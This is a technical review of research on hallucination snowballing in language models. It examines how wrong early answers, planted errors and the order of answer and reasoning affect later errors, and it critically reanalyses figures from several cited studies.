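Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, ran a control on the original question, though not on the follow-up about factors. They took the 500 primes from the snowballing study and added 500 composite numbers from the same range. When they asked for a bare yes or no, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got between 50.5% and 60.4% right, and guessing would get 50%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the June version of GPT-4 mostly ignored the request and called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two figures it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, come to 98.7%.)

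An earlier version of that paper had used only the primes, which made GPT-4 appear to have lost a skill between March and June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a test of the same models on 500 composites with no factor below 30, so a model could not rule out any of them as prime from the last digit alone. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The models had mainly changed which answer they guessed, and this caused a large change in accuracy on a test set of only primes.

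When Zhang and colleagues queried GPT-4 in April and May 2023, it called three quarters of the primes composite. Their question was plainer than the one in these later tests, so the model's default guess seems to depend on both the wording and the model version.

The same problem shows up in *HALoGEN*. Ravichander and colleagues gave 14 models the three sets in a format that asked for a yes or no first and then, if the number wasn't prime, its factors. GPT-4 got 86% of the questions wrong and Llama 3 70B got 87% wrong, while RedPajama-3B, a much weaker model, got only 39% wrong. Another set asked models to state how many items met a condition and then list them, and the correct number varied from question to question. On that set, GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination score of the 14 models, 63%, and RedPajama-3B scored 86%. RedPajama-3B's good result on the yes/no questions is therefore more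 likely to come from a default answer that happened to be correct than from better reasoning.

*SAC3* (2023) and *SCE* (2025) both test error detection on the prime and senator sets, keeping the fixed answers and adding artificial wrong ones, such as the statement that a prime number is not prime. A detector that flagged every "no" in the prime set would get a perfect score without checking any arithmetic.

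These first errors can still lead to snowballing, whether they came from failed reasoning or a default guess, because the definition concerns the claims that come afterwards. But the error rates from these sets should not be used to estimate how often models get this kind of question wrong in ordinary use.

Some newer models also answer "no" more often when a choice is phrased as a yes/no question. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on classifying legal texts. He asked them to choose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", then rephrased the choice as a yes/no question. In English, the rephrasing increased the number of replies equivalent to the second option by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Out of 3,394 replies, GPT-4o gave 1,265 of this kind with the named options and 2,145 with the yes/no question.

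Braun then reversed the question and asked whether the model *disagreed* with a statement, so that "no" meant choosing the first option. All five models said "no" less often than their earlier choices of the first option would predict (1,476 times against 2,129 for GPT-4o). The reversed question therefore doesn't support Braun's conclusion that the models lean towards "no" whatever it means, which he reached by comparing these replies with how often the models had chosen the second option. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish, and the shift towards "no" sometimes made the models more accurate. Braun's tasks did not include arithmetic or flight lists, so his results don't provide a correction for the snowballing figures. They do show that a one-word "no" can partly reflect the form of the question, and the divisibility checks asked for a one-word reply.

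### Why rejection does not establish the cause

If GPT-4 accepted true factors and rejected false ones in the control, that would show that it could recognise its false claim, but not that it made the claim *because* it had already said "no".

Models often contradict themselves even when they have no earlier mistake to defend. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) describes a simple way to measure this. The model answers one prompt, and a second prompt asks whether that answer is correct. The two responses are consistent if the second is yes. A model that approved every answer would therefore be perfectly consistent. The paper addresses problems it finds with this measure by adding randomness to one of the prompts. The separate-question test has the opposite weakness, because it rewards a model that never approves an answer.

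According to *RankAlign* (2025), models may generate answers they don't accept as correct and accept answers they would be unlikely to generate. This gap alone could lead a model to state a false factor and later reject it.

To measure the effect of the early answer, an experimenter needs to know how often the model names false factors when it hasn't yet said anything about the number. Asking "What are the factors of 9677?" suggests that there are some besides 1 and 9677, which pushes the model in much the same direction as its own "no" would. A more neutral prompt would ask the model to list any such factors or state that there are none. If false factors were just as common with that prompt, the early "no" would have made no difference.

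*HALoGEN* offers some evidence that missing knowledge doesn't explain the senator errors. Ravichander and colleagues looked up the senators' real colleges for 500 cases from several Llama models and OLMo. For the Llama models, the correct information was often in C4, a large collection of web text used in place of the models' undisclosed training data. These models therefore probably had the chance to learn the right college, but they may not have learned it. Even a model that had learned it could have retrieved the wrong one for reasons unrelated to its earlier "yes".

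### Separate questions as a way to catch errors

If a model rejects its own false claims in a new session, it could run that check before showing its answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2023, called chain-of-verification. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's factual claims, answers those questions without seeing the draft, and then revises. Answering without the draft matters most here, because the model then has no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

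In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected the supporting claims behind 87% of its wrong answers, so a filter that flagged every rejection would have missed only 165 of its 1,251 errors. The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, because most supporting claims are true and the model will reject some of those too. For example, if 900 of 1,000 answers are right, a check that rejects 87% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones would flag 87 wrong answers and 90 right ones.

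Rejecting a claim also doesn't give the model the right answer. If 13 doesn't divide 9677, some other number might, and if Hale didn't study at Pennsylvania, another New Hampshire senator might have. The model has to go back to the original question, preferably without its first answer in the context.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a test of chain-of-verification on scientific questions, without outside tools. The error rate among the answers the model gave fell from 21.7% to 18.8% on questions about molecules and rose from 5.8% to 6.0% on questions about crystals. For formation energies, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, it fell from 31.3% to 29.5% after a correction for minus signs that the grading program had misread. The paper attributes the small effect to missing knowledge, since a model that doesn't have the reference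 value can't produce it by asking itself again.

These results are consistent with the distinction between snowballed claims and knowledge gaps, but they don't test whether chain-of-verification removes snowballed claims. A test would need questions where the model makes a false claim in its draft but answers correctly when asked about that claim separately, and a count of how many of those false claims are gone from the final answer.

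A simpler approach is to have the same model review a finished piece of work in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to create 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts, then put five errors into each. The model found 27.1% of the errors in a fresh session with only the finished piece and 28.3% in the session that contained the production history. The fresh session produced fewer false alarms, about 3.1 per piece against 4.2. It scored 28.6% against 27.1% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the accuracy of the reports, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

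The first version of Song's paper claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session. In the revision, Song excluded one of the three same-session runs after finding that 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. The excluded run had scored badly, and without it the advantage over a single same-session review was no longer significant. The fresh session was still clearly better than a *second* review in the original session, which scored 21.7%, but the two conditions also used different languages for the review.

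*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that the comparison also changes two things at once. A reviewer in a fresh session loses both the earlier conversation and the original request, so any difference in results could come from either loss. The paper also describes another of Song's experiments, in which a second round of review worsened performance and raised false alarms by 62%.

Song put the errors into the work deliberately, so they were not claims Claude had made to defend an earlier answer. A fresh session might help more with such claims. But the experiment does show that a capable model can miss most of the errors in a piece of work even when it has no earlier answer to defend.

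Developers can also train a model to check its own answers. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) builds training examples from trivia questions, in which the model drafts an answer, checks it, and then either replies or declines. The evaluation counts correct answers, false answers, justified refusals and unnecessary refusals. The original snowballing test lacked the last count, which measures how often the model discards a true answer. The trained models suppressed false answers while keeping substantially more correct ones than a method that refuses whenever several sampled answers disagree.

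*RankAlign* trains a model so that its judgements of answers line up with how likely it is to generate them. This narrowed the gap between the two by 31.8% on average. *RankAlign* also found that adjusting the judgements to match the generated answers worked better than the reverse. Agreement alone is not enough to prevent snowballing, though, because a model would also become consistent about 9677 if it learned to wrongly accept 13 as a factor.

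## Planting an answer or a wrong first step and watching what follows

Experiments with planted answers measure how much a wrong early answer raises the chance of later errors. For a question Q, the effect is

P(later error | Q, wrong answer in context) − P(later error | Q, no answer in context)

Both terms involve the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the difference. An experimenter can let the model answer and then hide what it wrote, instead of planting a wrong answer.

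### Showing a model its first answer or hiding it

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, put 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. One question was whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The wrong option was always 50% above or below the true latitude, and the model chose correctly about three quarters of the time.

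A second prompt then asked for a final answer. The researchers varied three things in it:

- The model's first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx".
- Another model's advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx".
- The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100% in steps of ten.

This makes 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 conditions, and the model went through every question once in each. The researchers invented the adviser and made up its answers to fit the condition.

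Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. After opposing advice, it changed a visible answer 39.2% of the time and a hidden one 85.0% of the time. It never changed a visible answer otherwise, but the averages imply that it changed a hidden one in about 12% of cases without advice. This happened because the researchers sampled its replies with some randomness, and a small difference in wording can change a close decision.

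The researchers also measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right. Without advice, the model receives no new information about the city, so its confidence should not change. On average, it didn't change when the first answer was hidden, but it was about 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible.

To test whether the model was simply copying the letter it saw, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and planted the wrong answer as its first reply. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its own correct answer in only 8.8%, so it was taking the question into account. When a model firmly knows the right answer, it can usually override a wrong one in its own earlier reply, as the knowledge-gap account predicts.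 Still, Gemma kept a wrong answer to a trivial question about a quarter of the time. That figure averages over all three kinds of advice, so the planted answer may not be the only cause.

Another possibility is that anything written in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes, so that the prompt contained both the earlier answer and the facts. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The paper's main text says this gap is not significantly smaller than the original one, but a figure caption in the supplement says it is.

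Three other models also changed their answers less often when they could see those answers. The second column gives this difference in percentage points across all conditions, and the other two give the percentage of answers each model changed after opposing advice.

| Model | Fewer changes with answer visible | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer visible |
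|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8 | 36.2 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, usually changed its answer when the advice opposed it, whether or not it could see that answer. But without advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. OpenAI's o1-preview, also from 2024, reasons before it answers and still showed the largest difference, although the researchers could afford only 150 questions per condition. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed. The researchers concluded that it could not follow advice and did not analyse it further.

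### How a model can keep an answer and then give it up

Kumaran and colleagues found that models also give opposing advice too much weight. If a model has confidence c in one of two options, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

c′ = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

For example, if a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of 63%. That is a fall of 17 points, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule implies, averaged over all trials. A fall that large would take the model in the example to about 37%, so it would switch. When the first answer was visible, seeing it raised Gemma's confidence. After allowing for that boost, disagreement still lowered confidence by twice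 as much as Bayes' rule implies. The model in the example would lose 34 points from the disagreement and gain 21 from seeing its answer, so it would end at 67% and keep its answer.

This calculation applies averages to a single case, and the real changes varied with the model's starting confidence. But it shows how both effects can operate at once, with the larger one determining the outcome. GPT-4o's results fit the same description, though the disagreement usually had a larger effect than the visible answer.

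An adviser who is right 50% of the time on two-option questions gives no information. But when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. With a 70% accurate adviser, the threshold was 96%.

Gemma gave agreement roughly the right weight, about 1.1 times what Bayes' rule prescribes. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone doesn't explain the results, because general deference to others would have inflated the effect of agreement too. They suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too sensitive to disagreement, but did not test this.

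If the same two effects operate in longer answers, a model could stick with a doubtful answer while explaining it, when nobody objects, but abandon a good answer as soon as the user questions it. Nobody objected while GPT-4 was explaining why 9677 was not prime.

### When the answer comes from someone else

Kumaran and colleagues also told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones. They conclude that Gemma favours an answer because the answer is its own. This counts against the theory that a model mistakes its own guess for evidence from an informed author, since another model's answer should then count as evidence too. However, Gemma was also told that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have reduced the weight it gave to that model's answer.

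Tsui tested the same distinction by moving an error between the user's message and the model's reply. The test questions included trivial ones, school mathematics with planted reasoning mistakes, and real mistakes from other models' solutions. The measure, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

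A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 28.4% is a blind spot of 64.5%, which was the average for 14 open models without a thinking mode. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

These models could often correct the error, because they did so when the user made it. The result is what one would expect if their training data rarely showed people withdrawing an answer. But moving the error also changes where the model has to start writing. It must begin a reply after a user's message, but it can stop right after an answer planted in its own reply. In one of Tsui's examples, the model ends its turn without adding anything to a planted statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't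 separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-14B's accuracy with thinking mode off rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its 84.3% with thinking mode on. "Wait" both keeps the model from stopping and hints that something is wrong, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. Tsui also reduced the blind spot by altering the models' activations and by training a model on examples that contain corrections.

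Planted errors may be much easier for models to correct than their own. When Tsui put errors that models had made and failed to correct into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably missed some of the others because they lacked the relevant knowledge. The 64.5% figure therefore comes from comparing two positions for a planted error, and isn't an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

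### A wrong first step in the model's reasoning

In Tsui's tests, models with a thinking mode had a small blind spot. Some had a negative one, meaning they corrected errors in their own replies more often than errors in the user's message. Other experiments show that a bad start to their reasoning can still mislead these models.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, had two open reasoning models attempt 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 64 times each. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. They cut the reasoning off there, made the model answer, and counted the first step as wrong if that answer was wrong. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the accuracy of the full run was about 40% lower after a wrong first step than after a correct one.

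Part of this gap is correlation, because a hard problem makes both a wrong first step and a wrong final answer more likely. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of both first steps and final answers right on the easy ones but 10% of both on the hard ones. Even if the first step has no effect on the final answer, the model will be right 82% of the time after a correct first step and 18% after a wrong one.

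Liao and colleagues left out problems that the model always or never solved, and sorted the rest into three difficulty bands. The gap was 43% in the hardest band and 33% in the easiest. This removes some of the correlation, but each band still mixes problems of different difficulty. A first step can also count as wrong only because the model had not finished working when the researchers cut it off.

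Their next experiment did change the first step. They took the summary at the end of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and placed the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. DeepSeek's accuracy was 94.8% with the unaltered version and 28.5% with the altered one. For the other model, Qwen3-8B, it was 71.4% and 37.0%. The early text clearly caused these drops, but they are larger than the harm done by the error alone, because the unaltered version contained the correct answer and so helped the models.

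Liao and colleagues' benchmark, LaBoR, has a more suitable baseline, in which the model gets only the question. It pairs 53 competition problems with wrong first steps written by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers kept only steps from which neither that model nor a 14-billion-parameter version recovered. Among eight open reasoning models, accuracy typically fell by 3.7 to 11.4 points, or two to six of the 53 problems. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 47.2% with or without the planted step. These drops are much smaller than in the altered-summary experiment, even though the researchers chose steps that were hard to recover from.

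Training that made a model better at mathematics did not necessarily help it recover. Two of the eight models were further-trained versions of the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both clearly beat the original on the plain questions, but they lost 9.4 and 9.5 points after a wrong first step, while the original lost 3.7.

### Recovery from longer and later errors

For *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers picked ten AIME problems per model that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. They kept the first 15% of a failed attempt at each problem and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started the same problems from scratch, an effect the paper calls the "prefix dominance trap". The difficulty of the problems can't explain the drop, since both conditions used the same ones, but ten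 problems per model is a small sample. When the researchers had the model share short summaries between parallel attempts, the gap for a 14-billion-parameter model shrank from 19.9 points to 7.8.

Newer experiments vary how much of a failed attempt the model is given to continue from. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the attempts it plots, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate then fell sharply and stayed low. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) found that every model it tested became less accurate as the wrong opening grew longer, though models trained to continue from failed openings lost accuracy more slowly.

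A longer opening is more likely to include the decisive mistake, so these curves don't show that models become less likely to abandon an error the longer they write. To test that, an experimenter would have to keep the mistake the same and vary only the amount of text after it.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the thinking block and found that models often gave the right final answer without correcting the reasoning. The model may have detected the error without writing a correction, or it may have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. One variant hides the question to distinguish between these explanations, so that the model has only the corrupted reasoning to work from.

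Recovery is harder when an error has consequences beyond the text. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) can recover from 129 saved points in tasks that have already gone wrong. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of runs on its own and in 27% with a repair plan. Agents often recognised the mistake but still failed to recover. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors in one test environment but never fully recovered there.

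### How often further reasoning changes the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what reasoning models do after they reach an answer of their own, rather than a planted one. They collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight models and used another model to find every point where a possible answer appeared. Human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of the points it found. The researchers then compared each answer with the next one in the same solution.

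Reasoning after the first answer left that answer unchanged more than 90% of the time. For most models, it turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time. It took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These figures include first answers that were already right and are best left unchanged, so models may fix more than 2% of their mistakes. If 80% of first answers are right and further reasoning raises accuracy by 2 points, the model has fixed a net one in ten of its wrong answers, which still leaves nine in ten wrong. Kang and colleagues also found that models re-examine their answers more often on easier problems, which adds to the share of harmless confirmations. However, the study also counts further reasoning that returns to the same wrong answer as confirmation.

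A thinking mode seems to help with recovery more on some tasks than on others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with ordinary chat models on responses with at least one detected reasoning failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, the thinking models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as the chat models. On two other benchmarks, MathVista and MMMU, they recovered at about the same rate as the chat models and did better because they made fewer logical errors. This comparison is also observational, so the thinking models may have recovered more often partly because their errors were less serious.

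### Keeping an answer without defending it

Most of these experiments measure whether a model keeps a wrong answer. Snowballing also requires the model to make new false claims in support of it. Kumaran and colleagues' models replied with a single letter, so they could not give false reasons. In Tsui's example, the model that stopped after "The answer is 3" kept the error but made no new false claim. Liao and colleagues and *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* scored final answers, and a model can reach a wrong final answer even if every step except the planted one is true.

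*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* comes closer to measuring false support. It adapts tests of memory and evaluation from studies of people and applies them to 19 models after they have made a choice. It found that models may attribute features to the options, or rate them, in ways that favour their earlier choice. Attributing the rejected option's advantage to the chosen one is a false claim in support of the decision. However, the earlier choice may have been right, and a biased rating is not necessarily a false statement.

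*From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes a direct test of whether one factual error leads to others. Three models answered factual questions, and the researchers located the first wrong fact in each of 111 answers. They kept the text before it, substituted the correct fact, and had the model continue from there. They also wrote a different wrong fact for each answer to control for the effect of editing the text. They predicted that the correct fact would lower the rate of later errors by at least 20 percentage points compared with the original answer.

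A drop of that kind would show that the later errors depended on the first one, which final-answer scores cannot show. It would not show whether the model had the correct information. For example, a model given the wrong birthplace for a scientist might name the wrong local school either because that school fits the birthplace or because the model lacks the name of the school the scientist attended. The separate-question test would help distinguish these explanations, provided the question about the school didn't mention the birthplace.

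## Changing the order of answer and reasoning

If a model makes false claims to support an answer it has already written, writing the answer last should remove the reason for those claims. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how order affects accuracy before anyone had described snowballing. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they gave Google's LaMDA 137B eight example problems followed by a new question. The model solved 6.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, when the examples contained only answers, and 14.3% when each example worked through the problem before giving the answer.

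When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in the examples to after the answer, almost all of the gain disappeared. They were testing whether the reasoning helped only by helping the model use relevant knowledge, in which case it should work in either position. The table gives LaMDA's percentage accuracy on five of their tasks.

| Task | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer | Answer, then reasoning |
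|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| MAWPS (easier maths problems) | 43.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 49.0 | 99.6 | 50.2 |
| Joining the last letters of the words in a name | 5.8 | 77.5 | 0.0 |

In another control, the model answered after writing a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. It solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems, so extra tokens without content did not help either. Wei and colleagues scored only the answers in these controls and did not check whether the reasoning that followed a wrong answer contained false claims.

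### One question in both orders

One of Zhang and colleagues' flight questions shows what information a model has at each point in its answer. The one-way flights are F–K, H–A, B–F, N–H, B–M, N–G, M–J, G–L, H–E, G–C, M–I and F–D. The question is whether a series of these flights goes from B to E, and the correct answer is no.

| Part of the output | Answer-first format | Reasoning-first format |
|---|---|---|
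| Beginning | "Yes" or "No", based on the question and the list | "B has flights to F and M", based on the question and the list |
| Middle | The start of an explanation, based on the question, the list and the answer | "F leads to K and D, and M leads to J and I", based on the question, the list and the two cities already found |
| End | The rest of the explanation, or a retraction | "No", based on the question, the list and the six cities already found |

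Suppose an answer-first model begins with "Yes". Its explanation must then give a route to E, but the only flight into E leaves from H, the only flight into H leaves from N, and no flight goes to N. Any complete route must therefore include a flight that isn't on the list.

A reasoning-first model has written down K, D, J and I by the time it answers. None of them is E and none has an onward flight, so the model can answer from what it has already written. But it can still go wrong if it writes that F also has a flight to H. The real flight from H to E then completes the route, and the answer becomes "Yes". The false claim comes before the wrong answer and leads to it.

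### "Let's think step by step"

Zhang and colleagues repeated their three tests with "Let's think step by step" added to each question. The average error rate fell from 60.1% to 9.4% for GPT-3.5 and from 83.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4, and neither model got any of the senator questions wrong. Llama 2 70B-chat did not improve overall; its average error rate went from 66.7% to 66.9%. It did better on the senator and flight questions but worse on the prime questions, where its wrong answers rose from 248 to 367.

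The share of questions that end in a snowballed claim depends on both how often the model is wrong and how often it defends a wrong answer:

P(wrong answer) × P(snowballed claim | wrong answer)

The next table combines the three sets, for 1,500 questions per model. The percentages are the shares of wrong answers with a snowballed claim.

| Model | Wrong, original prompt | Snowballed | Wrong, step by step | Snowballed |
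|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 902 | 619 (69%) | 141 | 123 (87%) |
| GPT-4 | 1,251 | 1,086 (87%) | 58 | 55 (95%) |
| Llama 2 70B-chat | 1,000 | 946 (95%) | 1,003 | 937 (93%) |

GPT-4's snowballed claims fell by 95%, from 1,086 to 55, entirely because it made fewer errors. When it did make an error, it was at least as likely as before to add a claim that it rejected in a new session.

It would be a mistake to conclude that reasoning first made the models *more* likely to defend their errors. The overall share rose mainly because the mix of errors changed. GPT-4 had rejected its claims about senators least often, and those errors disappeared. On flights its share hardly moved, from 94% to 95%, and on primes it went from 93% to 95%. GPT-3.5 had rejected few of its false factorisations, and with the new prompt it got only two primes wrong. On flights its share actually fell, from 97% to 88%.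 (The paper's own average for GPT-3.5, 44%, is misleading, because it gives those two errors about primes the same weight as 139 errors about flights.)

A general shift towards "yes" or "no" can't explain GPT-4's improvement, because the correct answer is "yes" for primes and "no" for the other two sets, and the model improved on all three.

When the answer comes at the end, snowballing has to start from an earlier false statement in the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues read these outputs by hand and looked for claims that supported any earlier mistake. In one output, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three flights from city E, to N, B and C. There were only two, and in a new session the model correctly answered that E–C was not a valid flight. It had stated the number before listing the flights, so it had to invent one to reach three. This part of the output put the answer first, even though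 the output as a whole put the reasoning first. In the 2023 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues add that the prompt sometimes led to a right answer through invalid reasoning, and a count of wrong answers misses those cases.

### Three questions in one

Zhang and colleagues also combined questions in threes, as in "Are any of the following numbers not prime: 2171, 2843, 1289?" They kept the step-by-step prompt but tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the prompt had helped Llama 2 so little. The average error rate rose to 60.2% for GPT-3.5 and 56.9% for GPT-4. About 77% of each model's wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, or 46% of all answers for GPT-3.5 and 44% for GPT-4.

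A question with three parts gives the model three chances to go wrong. If the parts were independent and each had the error rate e of a single question, the model would get at least one part wrong with probability 1 − (1 − e)³, but errors were far more common than that.

| Set | GPT-3.5, expected | GPT-3.5, observed | GPT-4, expected | GPT-4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 1.2% | 42.8% | 20.6% | 70.4% |
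| Senators | 0% | 39.6% | 0% | 60.2% |
| Flights | 62.4% | 98.2% | 12.1% | 40.0% |

When Zhang and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models were again committing to answers early. "Step by step" does not specify what a step is, so a model can follow the instruction by taking the three numbers in turn and judging each one before trying any factors.

The wording may explain some of the increase. The senator questions now asked *which* of three states had had a senator from a certain university, suggesting that at least one had. The example about primes also contains a mistake, since the set was supposed to contain only primes, but 2171 is 13 × 167. If other composite numbers got into the test, the researchers counted some correct answers as errors.

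The composite results make "Let's think step by step" look like an unreliable way to control whether the reasoning comes before the answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 mostly ignored a similar request. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the model worked examples with the reasoning written out, as Wei and colleagues did, but the developer then has to know in advance what kind of reasoning a question needs.

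### The car-wash puzzle

A newer example comes from an app that coaches people for job interviews. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used a puzzle in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Models often say "walk", which would be good advice for almost any other errand over that distance.

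In an earlier study, Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the puzzle 20 times without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and it was wrong every time. When a ten-line prompt told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, it was right 17 times out of 20. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, was right in all 20 trials and in all of a further 100. Its thinking mode was off, so the visible text was its only written reasoning.

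Jo then put the same four steps inside the app's real system prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. Sonnet 4.6 was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for making the model give its conclusion before it worked through the steps.

One output from a separate manual test fits this explanation. The model began with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps and recommended walking to the car wash first "to confirm" and driving the car there afterwards. Next it said that the car had to be there to get washed, and finally it told the user to drive. The steps led to the right answer, but only after the model had given the wrong one, and the advice to walk there first looks like an attempt to reconcile the two. However, the model withdrew its first answer, and Jo did not use a separate-question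 test, so this is not a clear case of a snowballed claim.

The main experiment can't isolate the effect of order, because the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways. It included instructions to play a job candidate and to use 30 to 60 words in most answers, along with pages of rules about numbers and background details. The full prompt that Jo prints includes an instruction to lead with specifics, "not generalities", which is not quite the same as putting the conclusion first. A better test would keep the long prompt and vary only one line, specifying whether the answer or the reasoning should come first.

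The 40 trials also suggest more than one problem. With the first profile, no response mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model never wrote down the fact that would have corrected it. With the second profile, seven responses mentioned it, but only two of those also recommended driving. The other five look more like early commitment, though Jo's scoring program searched for set phrases and could have missed an unusually worded recommendation to drive.

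### Answer field first or last

In a fixed format such as JSON, the answer field can come before or after the reasoning field. Jo cites a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues that found losses of 10–30% on reasoning tasks under strict format rules, and notes that these rules can make a model answer before it finishes reasoning. Strict formats may also hurt performance for other reasons, so an experiment on order needs to use the same format in both conditions.

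*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this order in two open models that take images and text. The models returned an answer and a short rationale in JSON, and the researchers changed only which field came first. The effect depended on the model and the task.

In one task, the model had to decide whether a picture supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's F1 score for contradictions was 79.2% with the rationale first and 52.1% with the answer first. LLaVA-1.5-7B did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6% compared with 62.4% with the rationale first. On 1,075 easier questions about pictures, the order changed each model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. On 70 harder ones, Qwen answered three more correctly with the rationale first,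 and LLaVA answered seven more correctly with the answer first.

Some of the larger changes in accuracy reflect a preference for one option. In another task, the model had to choose which of two images matched a caption. When the first image was correct, Qwen was right 71.5% of the time with the rationale first and 42.5% with the answer first. When the second image was correct, it was right 55.5% of the time with the rationale first and 82.5% with the answer first. Average accuracy across both cases was about the same for the two orders (63.5% and 62.5%), so changing the order mostly changed which image Qwen tended to pick. If the first image had always been correct, putting the rationale first would have appeared to improve accuracy by 29 points.

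Liang and colleagues also trained both models on examples in the two orders. Afterwards, on the task with pictures and statements, both models did slightly better with the answer first for all three labels. This may be because the researchers had generated that task's rationales from the correct answers, so the rationales were short justifications rather than the working someone would need to find the answer. Such a justification gives the model little to calculate with when it comes before the answer. Before this training, the rationale-first format also produced more answers that the scoring program could not read, which would have lowered its scores.

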